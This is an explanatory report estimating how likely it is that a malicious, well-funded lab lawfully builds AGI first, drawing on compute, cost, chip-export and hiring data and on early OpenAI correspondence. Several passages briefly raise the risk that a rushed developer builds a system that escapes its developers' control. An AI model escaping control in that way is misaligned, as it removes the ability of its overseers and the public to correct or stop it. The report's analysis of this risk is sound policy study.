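# Could a well-funded malicious lab lawfully reach AGI first, and how much does racing matter?

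## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one, and people inside and outside those companies have long feared that the wrong developer might get there first. This report is about one narrow form of that fear, in which a well-funded organisation that intends to use AGI to seize power or do grave harm gets there first through research alone, without stealing, smuggling, hacking or defrauding anyone. How likely is that, and does competition among the other developers make it more or less likely?

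The answer depends partly on what counts as AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates have since moved much closer, and that a few writers think AGI is already here. If they are right, the race is already over and a malicious lab did not win it. The worry that a malicious lab could get there first is more serious under demanding definitions of AGI, because a system that can do nearly all intellectual work can also do AI research, which might extend its owner's lead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to a jury in Oakland, testifying that the first company to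 develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). Russell was a paid expert for one side, and his claim is a forecast.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

In AI, a lab is a company, a division of a company or a state project that develops models. A modern model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections. It is stored as a file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and such models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model.

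The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the large training run, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, and needs less computing but much more human labour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward good answers, such as correct proofs or working code. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, based on evidence from before December 2025.

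That is the cost of one system, and a lab that wants to lead must already be working on the next. Much of its compute (the computing power used to develop and run AI, measured in operations, chips or megawatts) goes to experiments that help it design the next large run. In a June 2017 email to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that compute lets a lab run one big experiment quickly or many small ones at once, and that 95% of progress came from the big ones (OpenAI, 2024). He said that a university group could keep up with Google until engineers learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, which had just happened. The smallest cluster that a serious competitor needed was now 10 to 100 times larger. The 95% figure is an insider's guess in an email to a donor, but the compute needed has kept growing. A month after the email, OpenAI had 600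 graphics chips in all, a small fraction of what one pre-training run now takes.

The frontier is the most capable set of AI systems in existence at a given time. Because it keeps moving, a newcomer that reproduces last year's best model is still behind. Downloading a model doesn't give the newcomer the team or the lessons from failed experiments needed to build its successor. Bengio and colleagues point out that the public knows especially little about the systems that companies use internally and do not sell. Any lab, malicious or not, could therefore be ahead for a while before outsiders noticed.

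### Three kinds of competitor

An ordinary rival might be a software company that has raised a few billion dollars and wants a better model than Google's. It tests its models about as thoroughly as the rest of the industry does, and its owners would be content to be rich. It may make the market more crowded, but the people who run it don't want to conquer anyone or cause a catastrophe.

A reckless lab intends no harm but accepts a high risk of disaster in order to win. For example, a founder who is sure that second place is worthless might halve her testing team to meet a launch date. When a colleague presses her, she guesses that the chance of a disaster is one in ten and carries on.

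A malicious lab is a developer whose controllers intend to use AGI to seize power or cause grave harm. For example, its owner might be a mining heir who pays his researchers well and lets them publish, but plans to take over his country's government once the system can plan better than the country's ministries and army. Most of his staff may not know about the plan.

The three labs could look much the same from outside, with similar chips and job advertisements, but they would respond differently to evidence of danger. If warned that a new system might escape its developers' control, the ordinary rival has every reason to stop and investigate, while the reckless founder discounts the warning. The heir has his own reasons to solve the control problem, because an AGI that disobeys him is useless for ruling a country, though his success would be terrible for everyone else. Only a malicious lab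 that wants destruction for its own sake could be indifferent to losing control. A lab can therefore be malicious or careless without being both.

Talk of "bad actors" tends to lump together different kinds of AI developer and people who are not developers at all. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates them more carefully than most. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that AI is about to give them. Quartz's summary of the essay lists misuse by individuals, particularly in biology, separately from misuse by states, especially authoritarian ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. An individual needs only access to someone else's model. A state can rewrite the laws that bind it, so requiring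 it to act lawfully is a weak constraint. A company that uses its own systems against the public comes closest to a malicious lab, and a safeguard aimed at individuals or states may do nothing about it.

### What counts as lawful

"Lawfully" describes how the lab reaches AGI and leaves open what it does afterwards. A lab breaks the law if it steals another developer's weights, breaks into computers, or buys chips through smugglers in breach of export controls (government restrictions on where advanced chips may go). It can lawfully hire a rival's engineers at higher salaries, buy or rent chips on the open market, read published research, and build on open-weight models. The legality of some practices is disputed, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities) against the wishes of the other model's owner. Laws also differ between countries,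 so a purchase that is legal in one may be illegal in another.

A lab that raises money by lying to investors about its purpose commits fraud and so is no longer acting lawfully, and it is hard to imagine investors who would knowingly fund a coup. That narrows the candidates to three: a lab whose owners spend their own fortune, a lab whose backers share its aim, or a lab that began with decent intentions but whose controllers changed their minds or were replaced when success came near. The third kind of lab would not have had to deceive anyone at the start.

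Leaving out crime excludes much of what people usually worry about. When Musk read in July 2017 that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote, in an email that OpenAI later published, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." That is a fear of espionage. Better security is the natural response to it, but does little about a competitor that lawfully hires researchers, buys what it needs and reads published work.

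### Where the worry comes from

Fear that the wrong lab would win helped create several of the companies now in the race. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). OpenAI was founded within the year. Musk feared that Google would be reckless. He testified in 2026 that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take the dangers of advanced AI seriously and had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans (Mint, *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*). He also feared that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, would be malicious. In a 2016 email he wrote, "If they win, it will be really bad news" (quoted in Tom's Hardware), and attributed to DeepMind a philosophy of one mind ruling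 the world. The emails document these fears but offer no evidence that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, wanted such an outcome.

Within two years the founders had the same suspicion about each other. In September 2017 they were negotiating a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted to begin with control of it. He described this control as temporary, shrinking to about a quarter of the votes on a large board. His co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever his current intentions, and that the point of OpenAI was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk broke off the talks the day they wrote. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report Altman's testimony that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to the company when he died, and that he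 said he might pass it on to his children.

Most of this came out while these people were in litigation. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and AP notes that each camp accused the other of seeking control. The letters of 2015 to 2018 are better evidence than the testimony, because the people writing them were not yet addressing a jury. The dictatorship that Sutskever and Brockman feared in those letters would have come about without any crime, through share allocations, board seats and a chief executive's title, in a company that hired its researchers and paid for its chips.

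A second strand of the worry came from researchers who study AI risk. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for the research group AI Impacts that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this likelier under four conditions:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
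- software, and not compute, is what holds progress back;
- the compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI needs little beyond existing techniques;
- organisations cannot keep their software secret for long.

Her evidence came from machine learning at the time, when small teams followed close behind large ones and reproduced their results with far fewer resources. The second and third conditions fit the present frontier poorly because leading systems now cost so much, although Bengio and colleagues report that distillation and training spread over many sites have made some projects less dependent on giant data centres. The fourth condition fits better today, but part of her case for it was that determined actors might extort secrets from researchers, which is outside the question of what a lab could do lawfully.

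Bergal's builders also differ from a malicious lab in that there are many of them, and they could cause harm by accident, without bad intentions. A malicious lab may be the only one of its sort in the world, and it usually has to reach AGI first to be dangerous. But Bergal also considers a world in which safe AGI comes first and cannot protect anyone from the unsafe AGI that follows. In that world, a malicious lab that came second would also be dangerous.

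### Four chances multiplied

For a malicious lab to win lawfully, four things must all happen. Such a lab must exist. It must gather the compute, money, people and knowledge by lawful means. Nobody, whether a government, a supplier or its own staff, must stop it. And it must then finish before everyone else. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(malicious lab wins) = P(exists) × P(gathers what it needs, if it exists) × P(is not stopped, if it has got that far) × P(finishes first, if nobody stops it)

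If the four chances were 50%, 20%, 50% and 10%, figures chosen only to show the arithmetic, they would multiply to 0.5%, or one in 200. Each chance after the first assumes that the lab has cleared the earlier hurdles. A malicious lab that has already raised billions and hired hundreds of good researchers is competent and well connected, so it has a better chance at the next two hurdles than a typical malicious lab would. Anyone who estimates the four chances separately, as though each concerned an ordinary malicious lab, will get an answer that is too low.

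Competition creates a race dynamic, which is the pressure to move faster and take less care because a rival may finish first. This pressure can raise or lower each of the four chances.

Racing could affect whether a well-funded malicious lab exists at all, because races attract entrants. Musk helped to found OpenAI to compete with Google, then launched xAI to compete with OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In July 2026 Musk conceded that helping to found OpenAI had sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). A race in which AGI is seen as the ultimate prize might draw in someone who wants it for malicious ends, but it might also persuade them that the field is too crowded to be worth the money.

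The race makes it easier for AI labs to raise money, but it also increases how much they need. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that investors had a "very large appetite" for a company aiming at AGI. By December Musk was warning that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year. A malicious lab would find capital easier to raise than in a less competitive field, but it would pay more for chips and researchers.

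A government that thinks it is in a race may loosen the rules for every lab, which would make a malicious one harder to stop. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's resolve to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Rivalry can also produce scrutiny. The News International reports that Musk has proposed giving leading labs a week or two to examine each other's models before launch, on the theory that only a competitor has a motive to be honest. These reviews would not cover a lab that never launches a model.

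Racing most plausibly hurts a malicious lab at the last step, finishing first, because leaders who are moving fast are hard to catch. Suppose competition raises the second figure in the example from 20% to 30% by making money easier to find, and halves the last from 10% to 5%. The product falls from one in 200 to about one in 270. But the same haste may lead a developer with no ill intent to build something it cannot control, a danger that Rendall and colleagues rank alongside being overtaken and being drawn into war. Brockman raised this danger in 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that "It doesn’t matter who wins if everyone dies." Such a disaster would also keep the malicious lab from winning, so a fall in that lab's chances does not by itself mean the world is safer.

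## How much computing power and money would it take, and can both be had lawfully?

A malicious lab that wants to finish first has to keep pace with the leading labs, so their computing power is the best guide to how much it needs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that in December 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under a million, and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, 615,000. These are median estimates with wide margins. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses.

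OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity year by year. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its capacity roughly tripled each year, and its computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

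### Sites and training runs

The largest AI data centre in operation is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to the November edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which led the September ranking, follows at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates its figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle may not be larger than Colossus 2. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a Wisconsin data centre in 2028, more than double the current record.

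Sites like these take time to build even for companies with plenty of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that developers needed between 1 and 3.6 years from breaking ground to reach a gigawatt of power capacity, including cooling, though the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. At that pace, a lab that broke ground in late 2026 would have its first gigawatt between late 2027 and the middle of 2030. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record the lab would have to match would more than triple during even a one-year build.

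It is harder to establish how many operations the leaders use in a single training run. The usual estimate is six times the number of weights that a model uses for each token (a fragment of text), times the number of tokens in its training data. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applies this to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and gets 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. For Kimi K3, a stronger model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, he estimates about 2.4 × 10²⁵, using LongCat's token count because Moonshot hasn't disclosed its own.

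As of October 2026, there seems to have been no public estimate for the closed models that led the field that year. Epoch AI says it has had little data on closed models since early 2025, and extrapolating from older ones is risky. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 did not follow this pattern.

The available hardware does limit the size of a training run. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the largest sites were due to reach about a million H100 equivalents in the second half of 2026. A million H100s running for 90 days at 30% of peak speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly a hundred times the estimate for Kimi K3. Labs divide their sites among many jobs, so actual runs are probably much smaller.

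The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with less than 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

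A lab that only wanted to copy the leaders might skip many experiments that the leaders had to pay for. MiniMax's higher percentage fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from only three companies. Either way, a lab that wants to be first can skip fewer experiments, because nobody has yet shown what works near the frontier.

### A budget for matching one leader

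Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre owned and run by a large US company costs about $8.5 billion a year. Most of this is the price of the servers, spread over their working lives. Epoch counts 24% of the servers' cost and 13% of the buildings' cost as an expense each year, to cover wear and the return investors expect on their capital.

Electricity costs little by comparison, at roughly $590 million a year. Epoch assumes that a gigawatt of computers runs at 71% of capacity on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14%, which means the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, priced here at 8.34 cents each. The yearly cost of the site depends much more on how soon the servers become obsolete. It rises to about $13 billion if they last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

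An owner has to raise most of the money upfront. Epoch's data-centre hub put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in late 2025, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects sites with the next generation of chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

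Suppose a malicious lab had set out to match OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI began the year with 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, and if it ends with 5.5, the middle of the forecasts, its average for the year is about 3.7. A lab with no customers wouldn't need all of that, because roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products for about a billion users. The rest went to research and training. If the split was similar in 2026, research and training would average 1.85 gigawatts, which costs about $15.7 billion a year to own.

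Renting costs more. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its compute, has committed about $50 billion to it for 2026, and half of that is $25 billion. The full $50 billion is about $13.5 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch's figure for servers that last three years. The companies that rent out the chips may expect them to age quickly, or may be making a good profit.

Epoch's model includes pay for technicians at the site but not for researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and well-known ones earn far more. The table below therefore assumes a thousand people at an average of $1 million. It also includes $1 billion for data, which is a guess. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, apparently told investors that skilled data labelling costs as much in China as in America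 and that half of his core researchers were doing it. The source is an unofficial translation by Momentum Works of a recording that Liang hasn't confirmed.

| Yearly cost, 2026 | Working | If the lab owns | If the lab rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, including power | 1.85 GW at $8.5 billion per GW, or half of OpenAI's $50 billion | $15.7 billion | $25 billion |
| Research staff | 1,000 people at $1 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
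| Data | Guess | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | | about $18 billion | about $27 billion |

Although the owner's total is lower, the lab or its lenders would have to pay the full purchase price before the first large run began. At $44 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping 1.85 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $81 billion.

The bill would also roughly double in the second year. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by December, the half used for research would average about 4.4 gigawatts in 2027 and cost about $37 billion to own that year. Keeping up for two years would cost about $57 billion, including staff and data, and nobody knows whether two years would be enough to reach AGI.

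*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference by combining better methods, copying and distillation. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a big breakthrough in method. A malicious lab could rely entirely on finding such a breakthrough and spend far less than $18 billion a year. But most of the compute in a research budget already goes to looking for better methods, and the leaders can afford to test more ideas.

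### Who could pay

The largest technology companies can afford the $81 billion purchase. Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, so the purchase would take more than half of even the top figure. Some of Meta's spending is for chips that choose which posts and advertisements its users see, rather than for frontier AI. Still, the spending is straining one of the world's most profitable companies. In the third quarter, Meta invested $34.9 billion, which was more than the $32.8 billion of cash its operations brought in.

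To help raise more money, Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares, which The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) describes as a tool for fundraising, pay and acquisitions. Meta says the shares will also keep its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in charge. This arrangement is legal, and it lets outside investors fund a frontier effort while one person keeps control of it. Nothing suggests that Zuckerberg has malicious aims.

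States and sovereign funds can also pay, and some already do. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, owns a site in the Gulf that it is building for OpenAI. Epoch projects that the site will hold about two million H100 equivalents by 2028. A Chinese state fund for the AI industry invested in DeepSeek. A government that wanted AGI to dominate others could find $18 billion a year without private money.

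Very few individuals could pay for this alone. Liang is among the richest people in AI, and *ChinaTalk's The DeepSeek Thesis* puts his wealth above that of Altman or Amodei. When DeepSeek first took outside money in May 2026, he contributed 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, to the $7.4 billion round, Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. That would cover about six weeks of the rented budget. A mining heir with $20 billion who sold everything he owned would run out of money within nine months. Only someone with a fortune of $100 billion or more could pay for two years by himself, and most of that fortune would be in shares that he would have to sell or borrow against.

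The remaining option is to raise the money from investors, who have become willing to fund labs that sell nothing. Mint reports that Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, approached venture capitalists in the autumn of 2025 with no product in mind. In January 2026 his lab, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million with 11 employees, one still in high school. Humans&, which wants AI to help people collaborate, raised $480 million the same month. After several founders left another young lab for bigger companies, a partner at the investment firm GV said he asks whether founders want money or want "to really drive an impact", but a malicious founder could truthfully answer that he wants impact.

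These sums are still small compared with the budget. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such young labs, which had raised a total of $23 billion over two years, or under $800 million each on average. If the labs had pooled all $23 billion, they could have rented the research half of OpenAI's compute, and paid the staff to use it, for about ten months.

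The best funded of the labs Singh describes is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. It had raised $8 billion by October 2026, including $5 billion from Nvidia. That money would last about three and a half months, but Sutskever doesn't intend to spend it that way. He has said that AI is returning to an "age of research" after years of scaling up, and he is betting that ideas will matter more than chips. If he is right, these figures overstate the barrier for everyone, including a malicious lab.

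Leading labs avoid the problem partly by selling their models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A malicious lab could also lawfully sell a good model, but serving customers would require some of the compute that the budget left out. The lab would also have to build a model that people preferred to Claude or ChatGPT before the revenue arrived.

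### Getting the chips lawfully

A lab in the United States can legally buy advanced chips. An American company buying for a site in Texas, for example, doesn't need an export licence, whatever its owner secretly intends. The lab's difficulty would be waiting behind other buyers. Epoch AI reports that compute is in short supply in 2026 and that the price of an hour on a chip has risen about 30%. It attributes this mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been signing contracts with nearly every large cloud provider.

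A newcomer could still get enough compute if it paid enough. The five leading labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100 equivalents were then in operation, and OpenAI used around 5% of them, some 870,000, for research, which was half of its share. A newcomer could also rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, since they own very few. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year. If a lab will lease a data centre to a direct competitor, an unknown company with cash could presumably rent one too. It would be bidding against Anthropic, though, and an owner with one large site to let will prefer a tenant that is sure to pay for years.

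Chinese labs face a legal limit as well as a commercial one. According to Transformer's July 2026 newsletter article *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's boss, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, so DeepSeek alone wanted more than a quarter of them. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

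The evidence for these remarks is weak in places. Bloomberg said in a report carried by Fortune (2026) that it had not verified the transcript, and neither Liang nor his company had confirmed it when Zhang wrote. Liang also had reason to stress scarcity to people whose money he wanted. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by posts about his comments, which would be an odd reaction if the comments were entirely made up. Other reports also point to scarcity. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) described ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushing to order the same chips in April, and the minutes suggest that larger companies received more of them than DeepSeek did.

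Liang's chip shortage may be worse than he estimated. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that he put the need at about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, a ratio of four Huawei chips to one GB300. Cunningham found that ratio reasonable for running a finished model, where speed depends mainly on moving data through memory. Training depends more on raw calculation and communication between chips, and for that he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. At that rate, Liang would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips, more than half of the company's yearly output.

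All these figures are for training a single model on the scale of the largest in America, and the experiments beforehand would add to them. By Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model even if it spent all of its new $7.4 billion on compute. But Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Huawei chips, available for much of a year, could support a smaller programme on the scale of Kimi K3. That model impressed Washington but still trailed the best American models.

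In the minutes, as reported by ChinaTalk, Liang says his larger competitors need Huawei's chips more than he does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He didn't explain the phrase, but it suggests chips that reached China in breach of the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and used remotely. If either account is true, Chinese labs have done more than a lab operating from China could do by lawful means alone.

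Chinese companies can rent chips that stay outside China without smuggling them, which Transformer describes as perhaps the biggest loophole in the export controls. In July 2026 Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to stop Chinese companies from renting American cloud compute. A second proposal, the Chip Security Act, would help against smuggling by requiring advanced chips to report their location. One site abroad, in Nusajaya, Malaysia, already has about 280,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch's count, roughly as many as Colossus 1. Governments may not know who uses such sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't tell how China uses its compute without a know-your-customer scheme, which would make providers check who their clients are.

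A change of policy could also widen lawful supply quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that supports keeping the export controls, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Critics usually argue that the controls push China to build its own industry sooner. Transformer's article accepts this but argues that the years gained are worth it. Cunningham doubts that the controls will decide whether China can build such models, though he agrees that they raise the cost and slow the work.

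Huawei is unlikely to end the shortage soon. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component, as Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Until then, a malicious lab that obeyed the law would be much better off starting in a country where Nvidia can sell freely.

### What racing does to the price of entry

US AI start-ups raised a record $222 billion in 2025, and the race has kept investors willing to commit large sums since then. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by January 2026 and $8 billion by October.

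The price of keeping up has risen just as fast. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion was about a fifth of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Its $8 billion is about a sixth of the $50 billion OpenAI committed for 2026. It fell slightly further behind despite one of the most successful fundraising campaigns of any lab without a product. So the race has probably not improved an outsider's chance of getting what it needs, and has probably worsened it for a lab with less famous founders.

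Racing also ties up chips that a newcomer would need. Epoch AI offers a naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and their holdings grow a third faster each year than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, and a newcomer would then have to find its million chips in the remaining fifth. Racing has a different effect in China, where many labs compete for few chips. Liang complained to his investors that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model and spreading resources thin, while in America about three companies did so and resources were concentrated.

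An outsider's best opportunity might come if the race faltered. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is most of the largest builders' operating profits, and that further growth after 2026 is not guaranteed. If investors lost confidence, labs would cancel leases and data-centre owners would cut their prices. A malicious lab whose owner had kept his fortune in cash could then rent a great deal of compute for much less than $25 billion a year, while its rivals struggled to pay their bills.

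The race helps a malicious lab most if that lab is already a leading company. If the people who control such a company turned malicious, or lost control to someone who already was, whoever took charge would have more than a million chips, contracts for several more gigawatts of computing capacity, and customers who pay for much of it, all without having to raise money or buy chips. Each year of racing adds to these resources.

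## How many researchers would it need, and would they come?

The budget for matching OpenAI allowed for a thousand research staff, which is fewer than the leading labs seem to have. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the company's filing for a stock-market listing for these figures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March and wanted 8,000 by December.

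Many of these people sell products or support customers. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks careers through public information, counted only researchers and advanced engineers. It found 20,900 at ten companies, or about 2,100 each on average, though it may have missed some (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

Much smaller labs have worked at the frontier, at least in the past. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, the leading model of its day. Anthropic began that year with 85 and had grown to 300 by Pasricha's count in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently made late in the year. Training runs have grown enormously since, so 375 people might not be enough now. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimates that Reflection AI, a young American lab building an open-weight model, has roughly 320 employees.

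### The people who know the recipe

In any lab, a few people decide how large the next model should be, and what mix of data and which training method to use. Most of the others write code, clean data, run tests and keep the chips working. Chinese researchers call the knowledge behind those decisions the "recipe", according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the hiring contest in China. A headhunter quoted there says only 200 people in the country can lead a large pre-training run. A recruiter at ByteDance recalls a target list of a few hundred researchers in 2024.

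Forbes Croatia's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake*, relaying Euronews, suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world can build frontier systems at scale. That number is a rough guess, and headhunters earn more when talent seems scarce. But such people probably are scarce, because only a few labs have enough chips for anyone to gain the experience.

According to 华尔街见闻's article, a large Chinese technology company has 10 to 20 star employees who each earn more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year, and a few people in each model team earn far more. A malicious lab might therefore need about twenty people who have already trained frontier models, along with several hundred good engineers.

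Engineers are expensive too. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock averaging $1.5 million each in 2025. Press reports that year described packages for top hires of up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Twenty people at that rate would cost $1.5 billion a year, and a thousand others at OpenAI's average would cost another $1.5 billion.

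The staff bill would then be $3 billion instead of the budgeted $1 billion. This would raise the yearly total for a lab that owns its chips from about $18 billion to $20 billion, so a malicious lab that can pay for the chips can also pay for the staff.

### What Meta got for its money

Meta ran the most expensive recruiting campaign so far. By the spring of 2025 its Llama 4 models had disappointed, and it had no reasoning model to compete with its rivals'. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also tried to buy Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which turned down the offer.

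On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg introduced 11 other recruits in a memo that Fortune (2025) published. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google's Gemini team, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. Zuckerberg wrote that the new group would try "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". A month later he made Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and one of the seven from OpenAI, the lab's chief scientist.

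Nobody outside Meta knows what these people cost. Sam Altman, who had a reason to make Meta look desperate, said that it had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers and called them fairly cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that he also denied the $300 million packages. Meta had a reason to deny both, since such figures could raise the next candidate's expectations.

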